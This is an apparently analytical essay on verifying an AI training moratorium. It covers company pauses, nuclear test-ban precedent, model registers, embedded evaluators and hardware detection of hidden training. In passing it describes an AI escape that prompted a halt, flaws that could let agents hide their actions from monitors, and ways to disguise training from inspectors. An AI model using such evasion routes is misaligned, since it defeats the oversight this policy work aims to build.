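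OpenAI said it paused because its monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the risks of developing models internally. Anthropic described its summer changes as putting safety before speed within one company, and separately called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together. Axios reports that in February Anthropic withdrew an earlier promise to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them.

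### Dates that outsiders could not check

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. The newsletter does believe that the company delayed something, because the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on October 26, already disclosed a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there carries legal risk. The prospectus is better evidence than an essay, but it doesn't let anyone check the length of the delay.

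OpenAI's September halt raises the same problem. By the company's count of 11 days, it began on September 20. According to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, OpenAI decided to halt development hours after a disclosure on Friday, September 25. If the Associated Press is right, the full halt lasted about six days, and OpenAI's count starts from the escape that led to it. OpenAI's August announcement gives no start or end date for the two-week RL pause in the summer.

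The public also learned late that the September halt had ended. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, the same day Le Recul published an article describing the suspension as open-ended, but did not disclose the restart until October 23. For about three weeks, a government or rival that had slowed its own work in response would have been relying on a pause that was already over.

OpenAI had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, which left the judgement to the company. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities that they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but according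 to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they had not verified the fixes.

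## Permitted experiments under the nuclear test ban

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each decided alone which work was safe to continue. Governments faced a similar question about nuclear weapons when they negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. States with nuclear weapons wanted to keep their warheads safe and reliable, and most other states wanted to end the explosive tests that designers use to develop new ones.

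The treaty has never taken legal effect because nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). Governments have mostly observed it anyway. Of more than 2,000 test explosions since 1945, fewer than 12 took place in the past three decades. North Korea carried out the most recent one in September 2017 (Lendon, *Good news*, 2026).

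### How small an explosion to allow

When talks began in Geneva in 1994, the five recognised nuclear powers wanted to keep hydronuclear experiments, very small tests in which a modified warhead core briefly sustains a chain reaction and releases a little nuclear energy. Engineers express that energy, the yield, as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. *Unfinished Business*, Rebecca Johnson's history of the talks for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), gives the yield limit that each government favoured.

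| State | Yield it wanted to permit | Multiple of the American figure |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kg | 1 |
| United Kingdom | About 45 kg | 25 |
| Russia | 10 tonnes | 5,600 |
| France | 100–300 tonnes | 56,000–167,000 |
| China | Officially none; perhaps 500 tonnes if the others insisted on a limit | 280,000 |

The American government called its 1.8 kg yield limit "zero". The figure came from a warhead safety standard, which requires that a bullet or a fall have less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a larger nuclear yield. France wanted a much higher limit, partly because it had not yet perfected the computer simulations that could replace tests.

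Britain and France also asked for an exemption based on purpose, which would have let states test a weapon's safety in "exceptional circumstances", perhaps once every five or ten years. The other nuclear powers opposed this, and apparently shared the worry of non-nuclear states that nobody could verify that a safety test was not also being used to improve the design. India and Pakistan replied that states should eliminate any weapon whose safety was in doubt. Britain and France dropped the request in April 1995. An exemption for safety retraining invites the same objection, and the equivalent of India and Pakistan's answer is to withdraw a faulty model from service.

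China wanted an exemption for peaceful explosions, but that proposal also failed. The treaty bans nuclear explosions whatever their purpose, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains.

### The zero-yield decision

In June 1995 it emerged that the Pentagon was seeking a limit of 500 tonnes on the yield of permitted tests. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had already worked out that designers could use explosions of 100 to 200 tonnes to study fusion, and so partly check new designs that use a little fusion to strengthen the blast. A paper in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists put the useful range lower for a state building its first weapon, at a few tonnes to some tens of tonnes.

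The difficulty of verification was at first an argument for allowing small tests, since inspectors could hardly tell what had happened in them. From January 1995, opponents of small tests used verification to argue against them. They said that if the treaty allowed small explosions, states would keep arguing about whether each one was below the limit, and preparations for a hydronuclear experiment could look like preparations for a full test. With a limit of zero, evidence of any nuclear explosion would be evidence of a violation.

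The case that small tests were necessary weakened in August, when JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, concluded that explosions below a kiloton would be of only marginal use in keeping the stockpile safe. By then, France's decision to resume testing had set off protests and boycotts of French wine around the world, and the White House was receiving many letters demanding a complete ban. France accepted a zero-yield ban on August 10, and President Clinton committed the United States to one the next day. Britain followed in September and Russia, angrily, in May 1996.

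The treaty's final text prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but defines neither term and doesn't list permitted experiments. India proposed a definition, but it would have banned a type of laboratory fusion research that India itself wanted to pursue. According to the Arms Control Association, the negotiating record is the basis for reading the ban as covering even the smallest explosions. The Daily Signal, a conservative American site, objects that the treaty never defines what it bans, though the State Department interprets it as banning any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction.

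### Subcritical experiments and stockpile stewardship

In a chain reaction, a neutron splits a plutonium nucleus, which releases more neutrons that may split others. Let k be the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If k stays below 1, one initial fission leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

fissions. That is 10 for k = 0.9 and 100 for k = 0.99, after which the reaction dies out. At k = 1 the sum has no limit and the reaction sustains itself. Above 1 it grows until the core blows apart.

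In a subcritical experiment, k never reaches 1. Scientists typically use chemical explosives to compress a small amount of plutonium and measure how it behaves. Some nuclei still split and release nuclear energy, but there is no self-sustaining reaction. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* counts 28 such American experiments between 1997 and August 2014.

These experiments are part of stockpile stewardship, the American programme for keeping warheads safe and reliable without nuclear explosions. Its staff take sample warheads apart to look for ageing, replace worn parts, and run computer simulations that they check against data from past tests. Clinton made long-term funding for stewardship one of six conditions for joining the treaty. He also ordered an annual certification, for which the heads of the weapons laboratories assess whether each type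 of warhead is still safe and reliable. If they lost confidence in a type critical to deterrence, the president could withdraw from the treaty and resume nuclear testing.

The United States also kept a basic ability to resume testing. President Trump relied on this ability in October 2025 when he ordered immediate preparations for new tests, although the country has not tested since 1992. A moratorium that let companies keep large training clusters ready would carry the same risk of resumption.

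Some states and campaigners thought the treaty permitted too much. Indonesia also wanted to ban simulated tests, and the Western States Legal Foundation, an American disarmament group, argued that laboratory experiments meant to replace test data violated the spirit of a ban. Germany and Sweden proposed banning preparations for a test, but the nuclear powers other than China objected that preparations would be hard to distinguish from legitimate work. MIRI's proposed restrictions on AI research are similar to the German and Swedish proposal.

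Weapons designers have continued to learn under the ban, but the National Academies report *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) concludes that the weapons a state can deploy with confidence will stay within the range of designs it has already tested.

### Explosions too small to detect

Clinton conceded in his zero-yield speech (Clinton White House, 1995) that existing monitoring could not reliably detect very small tests. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* argued that other countries could therefore cheat while the United States complied.

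The international monitoring network has improved since then and can now detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, according to *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026). That is the limit the Pentagon had sought, and 280,000 times the American "zero". In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a test in June 2020 and muffling it by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large cavern to weaken the seismic waves. The head of the organisation that runs the network said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test. China said that it keeps to its testing moratorium. The treaty has procedures for resolving such disputes, but states can't use them until it takes effect. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that in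 the autumn the United States blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to recognise a decoupled test.

Under a zero limit, governments therefore can't check for the smallest tests. They could accept that partly because designers can learn only a limited amount from explosions below the detection limit. Hydronuclear tests, for instance, can't reliably show how a thermonuclear weapon would perform, according to another paper kept by the Federation of American Scientists.

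### The treaty MIRI chose as a precedent

As a precedent for the compute limits in their draft, Scher and colleagues cite an older and weaker agreement, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground tests at 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A footnote adds the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They think the 1974 cap somewhat hindered the development of larger warheads, and that a cap on training would likewise obstruct deliberate attempts to build more dangerous models and make it less likely that a developer produced one by accident. They add that a precedent shows that governments can adopt such a rule, but not whether it will work.

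MIRI prefers numerical caps because they avoid disputes about the meaning of words, but disputes over measurement delayed the cap in the 1974 treaty for sixteen years. The two governments agreed on it in July 1974 but did not ratify it until December 1990, after experiments in which each assessed the other's methods of measuring yield, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Accusations of Soviet cheating stalled it in the Senate during the Reagan years, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* Governments could have similar arguments about how to count FLOP. They might settle some of these in advance by having inspectors estimate the size of a training run that the host country had already measured.

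MIRI's draft also allows exemptions, even above the cap, for activities that the head of the new agency considers safe. It combines a threshold with exemptions by purpose, and the test-ban negotiators abandoned both approaches in 1995. A zero limit would mean giving up far more in AI than it did in nuclear weapons, which partly justifies MIRI's choice.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the closest precedent for limits on AI may be a different treaty, the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), and notes its detailed technical requirements and verification. But START limited the number of deployed weapons, so it is more useful as a model for inspections than for deciding which experiments to allow.

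### Where the comparison fails

Inspectors can measure both yield and training compute without asking what the work is for. But nuclear physics has a natural boundary at k = 1, while model training has none at 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP. A model can learn from the first adjustment to its weights, and s1.1-32B learned to reason in a run far too small to need reporting under MIRI's draft. An undetected training run may therefore be worth much more to a developer than an undetected hydronuclear test is to a weapons laboratory.

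The closest AI equivalent of zero yield would be a ban on any change to a model's weights. An inspector could compare the deployed weights with the reference model, and any difference would be a violation. This rule would be as clear as the zero-yield rule adopted in 1996, and it would still permit filters, new instructions and most evaluations. But the United States accepted zero yield partly because JASON had found that weapons stewards could do almost all their work without nuclear explosions. Nobody has shown that AI developers could do almost all their maintenance without changing weights, and filters can't replace every repair to the weights. A better harness could also raise a model's abilities without any change to its weights.

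Maintenance also differs between warheads and AI models. A warhead ages, and its stewards try to return it to the condition in which it passed its tests. They worry that many small substitutions could add up to an untested design, much as ten small patches could make a model noticeably more capable. Model weights do not age, and a model usually needs repair because it always had the fault or because attackers have found a new way past its safeguards. The repaired version therefore has to differ from the one evaluators originally assessed. An annual assessment would still be useful for AI, provided that evaluators compared the current version with the reference model each time.

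*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) lists further differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build most AI, and making AI more powerful makes it both more useful and more dangerous. In Scher's view, another difference favours a halt, because nuclear weapons give a state an advantage over its rivals, while a misaligned superintelligence would destroy its maker too. This should make governments less tempted to cheat, but only if they believe the danger is real.

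The test ban restrains weapon designers mainly because they can't be sure a new warhead works without exploding one. They can simulate it, but few governments would rely on a warhead that had only been simulated. An AI developer can find out how well a new model works by running it, and a moratorium can't forbid that because evaluators need the same tests to enforce its limits. A moratorium would therefore have to restrain developers almost entirely through its rules on training.

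## Declarations, records and on-site evaluators

Inspectors can enforce rules on training only if they know which runs took place, on which models and with how much compute. Developers already keep most of this information, so a moratorium would have to start from what companies declare and give someone the means to check it. No government runs such a system for AI models today. MIRI's reporting rule would miss almost every safety patch. A fuller system could consist of four records.

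| Record | When the developer files it | Contents | What an evaluator could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model register | When the moratorium begins, and after every change | Each model in storage or service, its digital fingerprint, and the model it came from | Compute the fingerprint again from the files on the servers |
| Notice | Before a retraining project | Starting model, method, data, maximum compute, purpose, planned tests | Read the training code and sample the data |
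| Report | After the project | New fingerprint, compute used, test results, decision to keep the change or roll back | Repeat some of the tests |
| Compute account | Every quarter | Chip-hours by category, adding up to all the compute the company uses | Compare the totals with job logs |

### Fingerprinting the models

A digital fingerprint is a short number that a standard formula computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 formula produces 256 bits whatever the size of the file. Changing a single weight gives a completely different number, and the chance that another file would match by accident is about one in 10^77. Nobody can work backwards from the number to the weights, so a developer could give the number to a foreign government without revealing the model.

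A fingerprint shows only whether two files are identical. A small patch changes a model's fingerprint as completely as training a new model from scratch would, so the register has to record which model each version came from. Developers also compress weights to run them more cheaply, and each compressed copy has its own fingerprint. They could register the conversion program with each copy, and an evaluator could rerun the program on the original weights to confirm that it produces the same file.

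A valid fingerprint can still belong to the wrong model, for example if a company registers a stronger unreleased model as the reference for the one it sells. In the first weeks of a moratorium, evaluators would have to compute fingerprints on the servers that answer customers and compare them with the register.

### One patch through the records

Suppose a bank tells a developer that its coding model will write ransomware if a user splits the request into harmless-looking steps. The developer adds a filter the same day, without having to give notice because the filter doesn't change the model's weights. The filter misses some rephrased requests, so the developer decides to retrain the model.

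The developer's notice gives the fingerprint of the current version and describes the method as supervised fine-tuning on 2,400 examples, which takes about 9 × 10^18 FLOP on a model with 10^11 active parameters. The developer expects to try many training sets, as Chen and colleagues did, so it asks for up to 50 trial runs, or 4.5 × 10^20 FLOP in all. It also files a fingerprint of the training data, so that it can't later show evaluators a different set. A 30-day wait like the one in MIRI's draft would leave the fault in service for a month. For a project this small, the developer could begin as soon as it files the notice, and the evaluators could stop it if they objected.

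After 38 trials, the best version writes ransomware in 3% of the test conversations, down from 41%. But it scores 7 percentage points higher than the reference model on the hacking tasks, which is over the 6-point limit for a 500-task test. The developer finds that some of its training examples explained how the malware worked before refusing to write it. It reports the scores, deletes that version, removes the examples and tries again within the same allowance. The next version scores one point above the reference model and goes into service with its own entry in the register.

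The report on the rejected version is worth keeping because evaluators need a full list of attempts in order to pool the results of near-identical patches. They can't tell from the list whether the developer deleted the rejected version, since an offline copy would not appear on it.

### Where the compute goes

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a company could compile an account of its compute use. The company would log every job on its chips in a database, recording the type of work, the user, the model, the data, the kind of chip and the GPU-hours (hours of running time on one chip). The account would give more weight to hours on newer chips, which do more work in an hour. The company would then divide the total between capabilities work and everything else, and publish the result. In their example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's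 compute without pacing and 20% with it.

Anthropic has published a small part of such an account. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. The allocation figures cover one week, July 13–20, 2026. About 6% of the compute for AI research and development went to safety work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models, so the figure understates the effort put into safety.

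News reports disagree about a second figure, 12%. Infobae and Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* describe it as the share of AI-led research compute that went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all research compute that AI-led work used. The first reading would mean that AI-led research devotes a larger share of its compute to safety than the 6% for research overall, while the second doesn't measure safety work at all. Publishing the chip-hours beside each percentage would make this confusion less likely. It would also show whether a constant 6% share allowed more retraining each quarter as total compute grew.

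A moratorium would need finer categories. Alignment research and a safety patch to a model in service are both "safety", but only the patch changes a model that people use. Runs that mix safety with other training also need a rule. If a quarter of the tasks in an 8 × 10^22 FLOP reinforcement learning run concern safety and the rest are coding problems, a company could enter all 8 × 10^22 FLOP under safety, or only 2 × 10^22. The cautious rule would count the whole run against the retraining limit, whatever share the company enters under safety.

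### What evaluators could check from inside

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how independent evaluators could work inside a company. It focuses on the risks of a company's own use of AI, and mentions checking compliance with future pacing commitments as a possible later task. The access it recommends would suit that task. Evaluators would get the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, including to training environments, internal models, agent logs, documents and conversations with staff. The company would have to give a reason for refusing a request.

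An on-site evaluator with access to records, code and staff could match job logs to notices, read the scoring program of a reinforcement learning run, and ask the engineer who started it what the team hoped to gain. Testing a model through an outside interface allows none of this. Talking to engineers may matter most, because they can mention projects that nobody logged.

Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive details but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would state whether a redaction affected their conclusions. Evaluators would take serious concerns to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body, and to government if those steps failed. That order is reasonable for a weak monitoring system, but under a binding moratorium the board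 may have approved the violation, so evaluators should be able to go straight to the regulator.

On-site inspection is routine in nuclear power, banking and meat production, but those inspectorates have far more staff than AI evaluators do. In the first trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading.

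In October Anthropic gave a METR team employee-level access. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier lab, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Anthropic's own figures support his objection. Its monitors had analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents and blocked one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. At five minutes each, six evaluators working full-time would need about seven weeks to review the blocked actions. There would be far fewer retraining notices, but each would take longer than five minutes.

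### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's longest study inside a company, which ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the study was separate from the embedded evaluators the company promised as part of pacing. Nobody asked METR to check whether Anthropic was keeping to a limit, but the study is the best available evidence of what outsiders can learn from a company's private records.

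Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it received. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in each area, records of how efficient pretraining and reinforcement learning had become, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

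On November 5, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The estimate rested partly on the company's own index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had earlier (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Inspectors who saw only a compute account would therefore have missed the change, and they would need benchmark scores for unreleased models to notice a similar one during a moratorium.

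The study also compared one of Anthropic's public statements with a private one. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR had read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

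According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Nothing in the public sentence was clearly false, but someone who read only that sentence would have come away with a different impression from someone who saw both versions. A company could describe a retraining run in the same accurate but misleading way.

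Outsiders can't repeat METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the key evidence, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could report only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, in a passage reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check but defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

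His argument is a good reason not to publish the details, but it doesn't apply to a regulator, which does not build models. Under a moratorium, the regulator could get METR's full report of about 100 pages while the public got the shorter one. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the company for the full version now.

Evaluators who work from records that a company selects can find contradictions in them, but they may never learn of a training run that the company left out. They would need evidence from the chips to be sure the records were complete.

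### When companies sort their own work

The developer in the ransomware example wrote "safety" on its own notice, and an honest mistake in that label is as damaging as a lie. METR's reviews show that a company's account of its own work can be weak. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because the company had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions.

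Evaluators could take a random sample of jobs and sort them again. If a company has mislabelled a share f of its jobs and evaluators check n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 2% of jobs are mislabelled and evaluators check 150 at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But a company could put all its forbidden work into one large job, and 150 checks among 10,000 jobs would have only a 1.5% chance of finding it. Evaluators should therefore sample chip-hours instead of jobs. With 150 samples, a job that uses 2% of the chip-hours has about a 95% chance of being checked.

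Dean and Larsen concede that their basic logging method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a limit would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% despite those incentives. That would be accurate enough to confirm that a company had cut capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%, but not nearly accurate enough for a moratorium. If the error is a share of all compute, a company with 100,000 H100 chips could hide the work of 6,000. Running at a quarter of full speed, those 6,000 chips would reach MIRI's general limit of 10^24 FLOP in about eight days.

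Compute accounts can show whether a company's activities have broadly changed, but evaluators would still have to check large retraining runs individually. For small runs, comparing the patched model with its reference limits the damage if one is mislabelled. That comparison would not catch research that was labelled as safety work and produced better methods for later use.

### Rules that change without notice

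A company can also change how it classifies its work without changing the work itself. If it moved "reinforcement learning for reliable coding" from capabilities to safety retraining in its list of definitions, its next compute account would show more safety work, even though its chips were running the same jobs as before.

Companies have often changed their voluntary safety frameworks in ways that readers would have trouble noticing. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of the frameworks of twelve AI developers and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. For each material change, such as a weaker obligation or a higher threshold, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of it. The strict measure is

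silent share = (S + P) / M

where M is the number of material changes, S the number that the company's account left out altogether, and P the number that it mentioned too vaguely for a reader to know what had changed. This came to 64%. Leaving out P gives 30%, so more than half of the strict figure consists of vague announcements. About 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies were silent about 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings.

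These figures depend on many judgements. Zhu, the sole author, used a Claude-based system for the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. Repeated runs by AI coders mostly agreed, but AI coders can share the same mistakes. Some omissions may also be due to carelessness, since people who write a summary tend to list the changes they had in mind. No coding is needed to see that xAI published no account of four revisions, or that developers changed the text of nine files while keeping the same address or version number.

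A developer can disclose changes to its framework with little effort by publishing a marked-up comparison, as Anthropic has done with every revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2. Zhu traced one of these comparisons in full and found that it showed all five material changes, whereas the company's written summaries missed two by the strict measure. California requires a developer to publish a changed framework with a justification within 30 days. Zhu would also require developers to list every change, because a justification can explain the reasons for a revision without specifying what the company revised.

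Under a moratorium, the regulator would write the main rules, but developers would still keep their own category definitions and test procedures. They could file these documents in the register with a fingerprint, as they would for models, and publish a marked-up comparison and a list of changes with each revision. They should also recalculate the last few quarters' figures under any new definition, which would immediately expose the relabelled coding work.

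### Antitrust limits on sharing

A retraining notice states which model a company is about to change, how much compute it will use and what it hopes to fix. This information is useful to competitors, and American companies that share it with one another run an antitrust risk. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against makers of cardboard boxes who had told each other their latest prices on request, even though they had not agreed to fix prices. Courts judge most exchanges of information case by case. They are warier of exchanges about current and future plans than of those about old data, and warier still in markets with few sellers, such as frontier AI. A notice is therefore riskier to share than a report on a finished run.

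Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978, the Court rejected a professional society's argument that competitive bidding among engineers would lead to unsafe buildings. It might also reject a safety argument from companies that agreed among themselves to limit retraining and exchanged records to prove they had done so.

The antitrust problem mostly disappears if a statute requires the declarations and companies send them to a public agency, since a company that obeys a reporting law is not making an agreement with its rivals. Voluntary schemes carry more legal risk. Companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. They could also have a third party publish only old, combined figures. Until 2023, federal guidance for health care generally protected such surveys if the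 data were more than three months old and came from at least five providers, none accounting for more than a quarter of the total. The agencies have withdrawn that guidance, and with so few frontier developers, combined figures on their compute might not have qualified anyway.

Evaluators who work at several companies could carry information between them without meaning to. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising their work, limiting what they take off site and making them wait before they move to certain jobs. If evaluators share their rulings on what counts as a repair, they could describe the type of run and the reason for the decision but leave out the company, the model and the date.

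## Telling training from maintenance by watching the hardware

A training run that a company leaves out of its records still occupies chips, draws power and sends data between machines, and an outside inspector could measure all of these without reading code. The measurements can show that a group of chips is training a model and roughly how much computation it could have done, but not what the model is learning, so a safety patch and a capability upgrade would look much the same.

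### What an inspector can measure

The number of chips limits how much training anyone can do in a given time. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give governments 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, recording its location, the type and number of chips, and their serial numbers where available. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days and get the agency's approval to move chips. Scher expects large data centres to be easy to find, because one H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home. He also thinks new chips can be tracked from the factory, since he estimates that roughly three factories make the processors for all of them.

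Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. On their assumptions about chip speed, 1,000 H100s would reach the draft's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in under three hours and its general limit of 10^24 in about 12 days. Counting chips can therefore give some assurance that nobody is running a very large secret project, but very little assurance that nobody is secretly retraining a model.

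#### Power

Inspectors could meter the power supply of a whole building. When thousands of chips train one model, each processes its share of the data, then they all exchange results before the next step. Power draw falls by about 30% during the exchange, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Serving users doesn't produce this regular cycle, because requests join and leave the queue at every step.

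*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this beat as it speeds up and slows down, using a method first developed for sonar. From five minutes of readings, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

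A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% error rate would mean nearly three false alarms a day at every site. Kimpson and colleagues also combined the evidence over a whole day, which produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. But all their power data came from a mathematical model. Data centre operators keep real measurements private, and the researchers have not used real data to check the half of the model that represents serving users.

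A probe on each chip gives a more detailed signal. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models not used to build it. The weight update was the clearest sign of training. The method needs physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring, and they have tried it on only one kind of chip.

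#### Chip logs

Chips also report temperature, power draw, memory use and similar readings. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of Nvidia chip. Their classifier recognised training with 98.2% accuracy. Collecting the readings did not measurably slow the chips and gave no access to the weights or the training data.

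The classifier also flagged about 3% of the other work as training. At that rate, a company with 100,000 chips serving users could have 3,000 flagged at any moment, so inspectors would have to combine readings over time. A more basic weakness is that the company's own software reads the logs. Rahman and Tajdari say the scheme depends on signed reports, protection for the classifier, and readings the company can't alter, but they leave the design of that hardware to others.

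| Study | What it measured | Main result | Hardest disguised cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power draw of a data centre | At least 96% of runs detected in five minutes | 87% detected within a day |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the cables of one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Logs from nine kinds of chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |

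A developer could try to disguise a training run. In all three studies, disguising the run lowered detection but also made the training slower or less efficient.

#### Traffic between chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes network taps, which would intercept the data passing between chips so that a trusted computer could compare it with the work the company declared. Inspectors could fit some versions to existing chips, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware around the chip. Because the traffic includes parts of the program and its results, taps could reveal much more than a power meter, but companies would also want proof that the device leaks nothing. Nobody has yet shown how to confirm from this traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

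#### Repeating part of the work

Inspectors could also check a declared result by redoing some of the work. A developer would supply the code, the data and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The inspectors would pick a random stretch between two saved copies, repeat it on computers they trust, and see whether they get nearly the same weights. Scher compares this to cryptocurrency, where checking an answer takes far less work than finding it. Repeating 1% of an RL run of 8 × 10^22 FLOP would take 128 H100s less than two hours at the speed his team assumes.

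A match would show that this part of the run happened as declared, but not that the company did nothing else. Baker and colleagues would therefore add up the compute in all the declared work and compare it with the total implied by power readings or similar measurements. The comparison depends on an accurate estimate of the total, and Kimpson and colleagues consider energy use a weak limit on computation if inspectors can't trust the operator. This whole procedure is still a proposal.

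### Large pretraining runs and serving users

Pretraining a frontier model is the easiest activity to recognise, because thousands of chips work in step for weeks. All the measurements above can help detect it. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected at least 99.6% of the multi-chip training in their tests, although their largest machines had only eight chips.

Inspectors could make large training runs impractical instead of trying to detect them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, suggests dividing a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods. Chips in different pods could still answer separate users, but they couldn't efficiently share the work of one large training run.

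Slow links hinder training because each step produces so much data. For a model with 10^11 weights, each step produces an adjustment of about 200 gigabytes if the chips store it as 16-bit numbers. Sending that over a 10-gigabit link takes 160 seconds, while an ordinary run completes a step about every second. Text requires far less data. Scher and Thiergart think limiting bandwidth may be one of the most effective measures if governments need verification soon, because it uses existing technology and requires little access. It would also limit some lawful uses, since a pod might be able to handle text but not images or video. Scher cautions that better methods of training over slow connections could weaken the measure.

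A pod of 128 H100s would need about five years to perform the 2 × 10^25 FLOP that outsiders estimate for GPT-4, but only about nine days to reach the 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training in MIRI's draft. Pods of this size would therefore greatly hinder pretraining but do almost nothing to stop a developer from exceeding the post-training limit.

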